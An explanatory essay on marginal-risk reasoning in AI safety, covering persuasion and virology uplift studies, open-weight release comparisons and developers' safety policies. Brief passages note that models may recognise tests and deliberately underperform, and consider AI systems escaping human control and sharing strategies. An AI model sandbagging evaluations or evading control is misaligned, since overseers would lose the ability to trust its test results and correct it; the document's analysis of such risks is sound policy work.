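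The researchers tried hard to get the experts to perform at their best. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

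The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This complicates the standard of equal conditions. A study of whether AI argues more skilfully than people should make the conditions equal, and would find no difference, but a study of the risk from AI propaganda should let the model write at its normal speed, because a propagandist would. Some other conditions that favoured the AI were less realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues prevented people from pasting in prepared text, and text chat with a stranger removes the rapport that a canvasser may rely on in person.

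#### What would have happened without the AI?

The lead over experts measures the effect of replacing an expert with AI. In practice, a campaign could use AI to contact people whom no human persuader would ever have reached. For them, the relevant comparison is with no persuasion at all, and the AI's effect against the control group was about 12.9 points. If a share *d* of AI conversations replaces conversations with elite debaters, and the rest replace nothing, then:

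*average added effect = d × 4.6 + (1 − d) × 12.9*

The added effect averages 5.4 points if nine in ten AI conversations replace one with a human debater, and 12.1 points if only one in ten does. Nobody knows the real share, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it for future research. Comparing AI only with experts would therefore understate its effect if few of its conversations replaced human ones.

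The control group is close to "no persuasion", but its members still had a conversation, which separated the effect of political arguments from the effect of chatting and answering the same question twice. A no-message control group, whose members would answer twice with nothing in between, would show whether the chat changed opinions. If a pleasant conversation makes people more agreeable, the AI's effect compared with no conversation is larger than 12.9 points. The effect would be 12.9 points against either group if the no-message group moved as much as the chat group did.

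The control group also makes it possible to calculate how many times more effective AI was than professional canvassers at raising money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, hence the headline figure of "more than 3x". But the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is right, the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 down to 2.3. The difference in pence is much more certain than the ratio.

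When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, and they detected no effect on a new donation decision.

### From beating experts to raising risk

In the persuasion experiments, the expert and the AI each did all of the persuading, but a virologist's advice is only one of the things a biological attacker needs. An analyst who infers greater danger from a model's high score on a virology test has to assume that attackers lack expertise, can't get it elsewhere, can use it when a model supplies it, and can do everything else an attack requires.

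Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the virology test's creators, defended the first two assumptions in an interview with Chow. He said a lack of the right expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons had failed. If so, a model that gives expert advice to anyone removes an important obstacle.

The strength of this argument depends on how often bad advice is what stops an attacker. Suppose an attack needs both sound advice and successful laboratory work, and its chance of success is the probability of getting the first multiplied by the probability of achieving the second. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting sound advice without a model, perfect advice would make success ten times as likely. If the attacker already has a 90% chance, perhaps because the group includes a trained biologist, perfect advice would raise the chance of success by only a ninth. A comparison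 with experts could show the model outperforming every virologist in both cases.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, discuss two obstacles that written tests largely miss: hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think that sceptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skill, and note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. They conclude that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous. They give the virology test more weight than most tests because it is difficult and focuses on practical knowledge.

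Another objection is that the information might be easy to find without AI. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a LessWrong post, makes the point that if people do well on a dangerous task both with and without AI, the situation is bad, but safeguards on models probably won't fix it. An expert's score can't rule out this possibility, because experts aren't the people whose access has changed. Zhang and colleagues' control group largely rules it out for the virology questions, because its low scores suggest that models supplied something these novices couldn't easily find.

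### An early warning

Researchers who build these tests reply that regulators need some evidence before a trial is finished. *BioTIER* (2026) argues that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. SecureBio estimates that a set of test questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for a large uplift study, and that running it on each new model costs much less. SecureBio helped create the virology test, so it has an interest in this argument, but the difference in cost is real. The virology results came out in spring 2025, while results from the laboratory trial that used models of the same generation came out in February 2026, when newer models were already available.

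Expert scores also stay fixed while models improve. McCaslin and colleagues consider this an advantage over comparing a model with its most recent competitors, and a fixed baseline lets a regulator track progress over several years.

A low score can be especially useful if it shows that a model clearly lacks some knowledge that an attack requires, because the developer then has grounds for believing that the model can't supply it. SecureBio warns that this conclusion is sound only if the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance, since a determined user might get better answers than they did. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

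However, AI models have already crossed the "better than experts" warning threshold. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% on the virology test, above the virologists' 22.1%, and by 2026 the best models were scoring about 52%. Any model that improves on that old version will also beat the experts, so the threshold no longer helps a regulator decide which release needs stronger safeguards. The score itself can still help, but only if someone knows how much additional danger goes with a rise from, say, 40% to 50%.

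SecureBio proposes connecting the tests to uplift trials. Researchers would record where a model misled participants in a laboratory, write test questions about the same mistakes, and check whether models that do better on those questions also help people more. If so, researchers could use a few expensive trials to interpret scores from many cheap tests. Nobody has yet shown that better scores predict more help, and the laboratory trial produced so few successes that this would be hard to establish from that trial alone.

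## When should a new model be compared with models already available?

When a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the most important comparison is with models people can already download, because publication helps attackers only as far as the new model surpasses what they already have. An expert's score on a virology test is less useful for this decision because it stays the same whichever models are available. A developer choosing safeguards for a hosted model, which people use through the developer's own service, has less need to compare it with downloadable models.

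### Publishing weights and protecting a hosted model

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once it has published the weights. If it keeps the weights private, attackers can still use the strongest open-weight models already available, so those models are the natural comparators for a new open-weight release.

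In principle, the same reasoning applies to safeguards on a hosted model, since a blocked attacker can download another model. But the developer can add safeguards without predicting how long its lead will last, and relax them if open-weight models catch up. Honest users also usually lose less from safeguards than from not having the model at all.

Not every attacker would switch, either. Tse and colleagues point out that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill. A novice who can use a chatbot in a browser may be unable to run these models, at least until someone more skilled publishes an easier version.

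A developer choosing safeguards mainly needs to know whether the model would be dangerous without them. Anthropic tested this for Claude Opus 4 in a trial with a control group. That group had only the internet, so the uplift would have been the same even if a rival had published equally capable weights the week before.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes its tests of the larger model. Because OpenAI could do so little once the weights were public, it put more emphasis than before on the difference between the new model and existing technology.

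Anyone with the weights can train the model further, so the researchers tested both the ordinary model and versions they had trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and over a million dollars for computing, who could adapt such a model but not build one from scratch.

In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much web browsing might add to an open-weight model. For the closed model, it used a version of its own o3 that does not refuse dangerous questions.

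The comparison with o3 instead addressed the absolute level of danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "High" level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. This comparison doesn't measure the marginal risk of publishing weights, because nobody could download o3.

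These are the biology results for the version of gpt-oss with extra training:

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
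| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

The ordinary version of gpt-oss had a smaller lead. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near its level. A later index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives gpt-oss 140.8 points, DeepSeek R1 142.2 and Qwen3 Thinking 145.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the index does not show that gpt-oss was ahead overall.

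In cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3. Gpt-oss scored lower on every set of hacking puzzles, and the extra training made little difference. In simulated networks that an attacker has to break into step by step, no model succeeded without hints. The study therefore doesn't establish whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the models people could already download. But gpt-oss fell short of o3, which OpenAI considered well below High, and if that judgement was right, the missing comparison matters much less.

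OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already freely available but would not substantially advance it, and said that this contributed to its decision to release the model. The researchers had not given the rival models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. If a new model has only a small lead in a comparison that favours it, that is good evidence that its lead would also be small under equal conditions.

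The troubleshooting result is harder to dismiss. Even the ordinary version of gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models on that test, so its lead doesn't depend on the extra training. The test is also closer to practical laboratory help than most written tests, because its questions came from procedures that PhD biologists had used themselves and that weren't available online. OpenAI reported this lead but set no limit on how large a lead would be acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to define a "minimal" or a "substantial" increase over a suitable base case, and to leave a margin of safety. Without such a limit, readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that the increase was small enough.

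Comparators of this kind also go out of date quickly. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its tests covered only one of the three open-weight rivals. Qwen3 Thinking appeared 11 days before gpt-oss.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a new model is clearly ahead of the ones people can download, the next step is to estimate how long it would stay ahead. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of three months of general progress. By May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the period since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

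Estimates for cybersecurity are mostly longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

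Other researchers got similar results. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an estimate of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on Z.AI's later GLM-5.3.

| Source | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models released January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
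| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the cyber gap narrowed, but Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it can't show whether the gap has widened again. AISI also warns against applying its results to other capabilities. A regulator can't use the cyber figure to estimate how long open-weight models will take to match a closed model in virology, and the general index may hide a large lead in one subject.

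Every row is also limited because researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. The advances that take longest to copy are therefore missing from the data until then. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Measuring how far a model lags in ability also leaves out price. One run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. A weaker model can still add risk if attackers can afford many more attempts with it.

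### From months to harm

A temporary lead does a limited amount of extra harm, which a simple formula can approximate:

*extra expected harm ≈ (h₁ − h₀) × T*

Here *h₁* is the expected harm per year if the developer publishes the new model, *h₀* is the harm per year with the models already available, and *T* is the time in years until another open-weight model would have matched the new one anyway. After that, attackers would have the same ability whether or not the developer had published the new model.

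Take the invented success rates from the first section, 8% with an existing open-weight model and 10% with the new one. At 1,000 attempts a year, each year of early access brings 20 extra successful attacks:

*lead of 4 months: 20 × 4/12 ≈ 7 extra attacks*

*lead of 12 months: 20 × 12/12 = 20 extra attacks*

The right value of *T* depends on who is publishing. If a company released the weights of the best closed model, the lags in the table would be a reasonable starting point. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by several months but led the open-weight models, so its *T* was the time until another open-weight developer caught up. *T* is zero for a model that only equals existing open-weight ones.

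The formula can be badly wrong when the developer can't reverse the release. *T* is then a forecast, and its average value matters more than its most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that others catch up in 4 months and a 10% chance that they take 5 years, perhaps because rivals stop publishing weights. The average is 9.6 months, so the expected number of extra attacks is 16, not 7. If the developer had offered the model only as a hosted service, it could have cut off access when the attacks began.

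Imitation causes a less obvious error. Developers can learn from published weights, and Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of openness. Suppose that rivals would have needed 12 months to match the new model on their own, but need only 4 because they can study it. Using the observed 4 months as *T* in the formula gives 7 extra attacks. But for the 8 months after the first rival catches up, attackers still have a stronger ability than they would have had without the new model. The correct *T* is therefore 12 months, which gives 20 extra attacks. If imitation also brings forward the next, more capable generation, the true figure is higher.

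Modifying a model after release changes how many attacks succeed each year. If outsiders improve the new model until 12% of attempts succeed, compared with 8% for existing models, the difference grows to 40 attacks a year. But they may also improve the existing models, and if those reach 10%, the difference falls back to 20. The fair comparison is between the best modified version of each model, but OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to make that comparison.

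The formula also treats every month of the lead as equally harmful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers can download models with similar abilities. An early release removes that time, so the extra attacks are likely to be most frequent in the first few months.

### Could small open-weight models do what Mythos did?

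A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview also concerned the size of a closed model's lead. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and limited access to it, saying that it had found thousands of unknown flaws in important software and could build attacks to exploit them. Within days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, could recover much of the same analysis. If so, withholding Mythos would prevent less harm than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

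Fort tested eight models on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results varied on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b worked out the full problem, Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

However, the small models and Mythos did not have the same task:

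| | Mythos Preview, as Fort describes it | The small models |
|---|---|---|
| Code to examine | Whole collections of files, ranked by exposure to attack | The one function containing the flaw |
| Hints | An instruction to look for flaws | What the function did and, for FreeBSD, which value came from the network |
| Tools | Could run programs and check for crashes | None; a single reply |
| Result | A flaw found and a working attack | A description of the flaw |

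The small models had an easier search than Mythos but no tools. When Fort then asked them how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, he also told them which of the system's protections did not apply. None found Mythos's solution to the hardest part of the attack. Several suggested alternatives, but Fort did not test them. He says his experiments do not show open-weight models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

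Tests two days later showed more clearly how much the choice of function had helped the models. After a reader found that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions. They found the real flaw in all 18 runs, but recognised the repaired code as safe in only 6 of 18. At that rate, a search through 10,000 safe functions would produce about 6,700 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary code, since a repaired function looks very much like the broken one, but someone would still have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

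Fort responds that a well-designed system around the model can choose which code to examine and filter out the mistakes. His company, AISLE, sells such a system, so he has a commercial interest in that view, as Anthropic has in the view that its model is exceptional. He also has some evidence, since AISLE's system, using a range of models, had already found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed. But that result came from the system with all its models, so it doesn't show how well a small open-weight model would do working alone.

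In a second replication, by Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in three runs out of three and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder. Both models are closed, so the result concerns what Mythos added to products already on the market and doesn't settle what it added to models people could download.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding software flaws from exploiting them, which explains much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview. On about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models with the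 same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In the heavily checked code of curl, a tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

*T* may therefore differ between the steps of an attack. Fort's results suggest that it was close to zero for recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out. For exploitation, open-weight models would need roughly 11 to 14 months to catch up if they normally trail the trend by 4 to 7 months and Mythos was 7 months ahead of it. This estimate is rough because it adds figures from different tests and assumes steady progress.

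By autumn 2026, open-weight models could exploit some software flaws. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The published fixes made this easier, however, because they revealed where the flaws were.

To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to give Mythos and the small models the same whole programs, tools and budget, and count their false alarms. They would then have to repeat the test with the flawed function pointed out to all the models. The difference between the two rounds would show how much of Fort's result came from the hints.

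### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. Under the framework, the comparison with proprietary models also determines which precautions a developer should take. A model that exceeds the best proprietary models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model that matches them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only lighter measures.

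This scale can understate the marginal risk of an open-weight model that trails the closed frontier, because closed models of equal ability may have safeguards that it lacks. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in cyber but was still probably the most capable hacking model anyone could download. Depending on what "well below" means, the framework could assign such a model the lightest precautions.

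Tse and colleagues use fixed "red lines" alongside the scale for dangers such as biological weapons. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses one, regardless of what other models can do. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and the developer can't monitor them.

A comparison made on the day a model is released does not settle how much harm may follow. Later training can weaken the model's safeguards. Better reasoning can make misuse more practical if users can still get round the model's refusals, as DeepSeek-R1 illustrates. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the scores in the comparison may be wrong from the start.

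They recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the developer makes a material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. They also recommend releasing models in stages, because a developer that finds a problem can hold back the next version but can't recall one it has already released. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a hosted service, and published the weights only after the safety tests. It could still have stopped the release at each stage before it published the weights. The tests covered one model at a time, and the framework also calls for a separate review of whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk.

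## What happens when the baseline rises with each release?

If developers compare each new model with the best one available, the baseline rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model. Each release can then seem to add little risk even as the total risk becomes very large. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) contrast this moving baseline, which they call "post-AI", with a fixed "pre-AI" baseline such as the technology of 2023. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

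Readers can't interpret a claim that a model adds "no significant marginal risk" unless they know the baseline. The claim means that the model is little more dangerous than a search engine if the baseline is pre-AI, but if the baseline is post-AI, it means that the model is little more dangerous than existing models, which could themselves be very dangerous.

### Ten small steps

Suppose that 5% of attackers succeed with only the internet, and that each of ten releases raises the success rate by 10% over the release before it. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any series of small increases:

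*5% × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ 5% × 2.6 ≈ 13%*

| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 4th | 7.3% | 10% | 46% |
| 8th | 10.7% | 10% | 114% |
| 10th | 13.0% | 10% | 159% |

A rule that allowed increases of up to 10% over existing models would allow all ten releases, but one that allowed no more than a doubling since the start would stop the eighth. Each increase is also larger than the last, because it is a tenth of a larger number. The first release adds 0.5 percentage points and the tenth adds 1.2.

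The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this build-up "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues also warn that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry.

An increase in risk might go unnoticed partly because trials can lack the statistical power to detect small changes. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 31,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5%, but only about 200 in each group for a rise from 5% to 13%. A developer who tests each model only against the last one could therefore run ten careful trials, find nothing significant in any, and miss an increase that a single comparison with the internet would probably have revealed.

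Critics of marginal risk have pointed out two further weaknesses in a limit on each release. A developer can satisfy it by taking smaller steps, since two increases of just under 5% have the same effect as one of 10%. The limit also doesn't account for the number of developers. If one company raises the success rate by 1% a month over the best available model, the rate grows by 13% in a year. If ten companies each do so in turn every month, it more than triples (1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3). A limit on the total increase per year would solve both problems, but someone would then have to divide the allowance among competing companies.

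### What safety policies say about competitors

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out the precautions that particular dangerous capabilities would require. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

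| Company and version | How other models can affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a highly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
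| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the comparison with the baseline to decide how well to protect a model. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use it earlier, to help decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Outsiders are less likely to notice the effect of a rising baseline at these three companies, because it doesn't involve lowering a safeguard, which the company would have to announce.

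On a literal reading of Meta's definition, if two companies release models that could each enable the same catastrophic attack, neither model is critical, because the other would still make the attack possible. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition. They compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who developed a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can claim that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

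OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards are the most detailed. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company must first rigorously confirm that another developer has such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

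The requirement to stay "more protective" still lets a company weaken its safeguards almost to a rival's level. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempted misuse and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could cut its own to 21% and still meet the requirement. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and according to Williams and colleagues, companies' frameworks don't explain how they would judge whether that condition is met. However, the requirement does prevent two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, so their safeguards can't fall below those of the least careful rival.

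Google DeepMind has partly moved in the other direction. In February 2025, it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still says that some precautions have much less social value unless the whole industry takes them.

### How Anthropic changed its default

Anthropic's policy has changed more than the others. The first version, in 2023, left other companies' models out of the baseline because it held that their catastrophic risk would not make Anthropic's acceptable. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic added the broader provision in the table, reasoning that if a rival had already passed the threshold without equivalent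 safeguards, Anthropic would add little risk by lowering its own safeguards. It also promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections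 against biological misuse, from stricter industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall risk reduction.

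The 2026 policy reverses what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to keep its strict safeguards unless it learned that another developer lacked them. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it will often lack that evidence. Without it, Anthropic can decide for itself whether to delay, though the policy says the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

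The rewritten policy also requires Anthropic to be more open about its use of marginal risk. In its regular Risk Reports, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if the company's marginal contribution is small. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits it expects and report what it did to encourage regulation. The chief executive and another company officer normally decide, but if the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company.

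Anthropic still uses a fixed baseline for one purpose, its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace a scarce specialist whom an attacker would *otherwise* have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so the baseline is fixed but includes chatbots such as GPT-4. Anthropic can therefore find a model dangerous by this standard and still justify going ahead by comparing it with a moving baseline.

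### Would one company's safeguards make a difference?

The case for a moving baseline is that safeguards on one model prevent little misuse if attackers can switch to an equally capable model without them. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on this argument, while the other four companies give no detailed justification. Its strength depends on how many attackers would switch:

*attacks prevented = attempts × share who don't switch × (success with the model − success without it)*

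Suppose that 10% of attackers succeed with either of two models and 5% succeed with only the internet. Out of 1,000 attempts, safeguards on one model prevent no successful attacks if everyone switches to the other, 5 if nine in ten do, and 25 if half do. Safeguards cost money and sometimes block honest users, but preventing 5 attacks clearly justifies them if each attack might kill thousands of people.

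Williams and colleagues list three conditions for total misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's, but they doubt that any of them holds.

- **Attackers know about the rival's model.** Many may not realise that it can help them, and may use a better-known model instead. Removing the safeguards from the famous model would then help people who would never have tried the obscure one.
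- **Attackers can switch easily.** Williams and colleagues think this is probably true in most cases, though less so for a switch from a closed model to an open-weight one.
- **Attackers gain nothing from using both models.** This is the condition they think least likely to hold, because models have different strengths.

The formula already accounts for attackers who don't know about the other model or find it hard to switch, because both reduce the share who switch. Combining models raises the success rate itself. If people with both models succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%, removing the second model's safeguards brings 20 extra successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, even if every attacker already knew about the first model and could use it for free. The case for lowering safeguards is therefore strongest when the rival's model is well known, easy to use and at least as good at every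 step of an attack, and it is weak when the rival's model is a little-known open-weight one that needs expensive hardware.

A company also has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, even with full access to the model. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some of their safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues add that commercial pressure could bias a company towards the conclusion that would save it money.

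Mistakes become more likely as the number of rivals grows, because one poorly protected model is enough to justify lower safeguards. Suppose a company assesses five rivals and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any one of them is equally capable and less protected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is:

*1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%*

### Harm that grows with the number of users

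Attackers can look for the least protected model, but most people who come to harm by accident use whatever product they already have. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis", meaning a loss of contact with reality that a chatbot encourages. For such accidents, the effect of removing a safeguard is roughly:

*added harm = the company's own users × (rate of harm without the safeguard − rate with it)*

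If a chatbot has 100 million users, and a safeguard cuts serious harm from one user in 100,000 a year to one in a million, removing the safeguard harms 900 more people a year, whatever safeguards a rival has. A second unsafe product exposes a second group of people, so a company can't justify removing a safeguard by saying that a rival already operates without one.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison works well for accidents but less well for misuse. A competitor's crashes don't make an aviation company's own precautions less effective, but an attacker can get round one AI company's safeguards by using another company's model.

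Loss of control is closer to the accident case. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second nearly doubles the risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped systems might also exchange code and strategies, which would raise the total risk further. The increase may be smaller because developers use similar technology. If the same hidden flaw would cause both models to fail, the second adds little to the chance that something goes wrong. But more developers also means more competition, which may lead all of them to take greater risks.

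### Should anyone use marginal risk at all?

Some critics would abandon the concept of marginal risk. They imagine two biology laboratories, each so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and rightly argue that neither is excused by the other's risk. But marginal risk, correctly calculated, leads to the same conclusion. The second laboratory raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so its marginal risk is almost its entire risk.

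For independent risks like these, one developer's marginal risk is much smaller than its own risk only when a catastrophe is already likely without that developer. This was true of the three developers in the first section, whose marginal risk was only 3.2 percentage points each. The excuse that others would cause the catastrophe anyway is therefore strongest when the total risk is least tolerable, which is a good reason to always check the absolute risk before accepting a low marginal risk.

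The critics also object that judging systems by their marginal risk discourages cooperation. They argue that companies should agree not to build intolerably dangerous systems, and that a policy that takes rivals' recklessness for granted makes it seem normal not to try. Defenders reply that people in AI rarely justify their work by its small marginal risk, and do it because they think their involvement makes a good outcome more likely. This claim about benefits needs its own evidence, particularly from a company that profits if people believe it. Anthropic's current policy uses both arguments, which is presumably why it calls for an analysis of benefits alongside the comparison with competitors.

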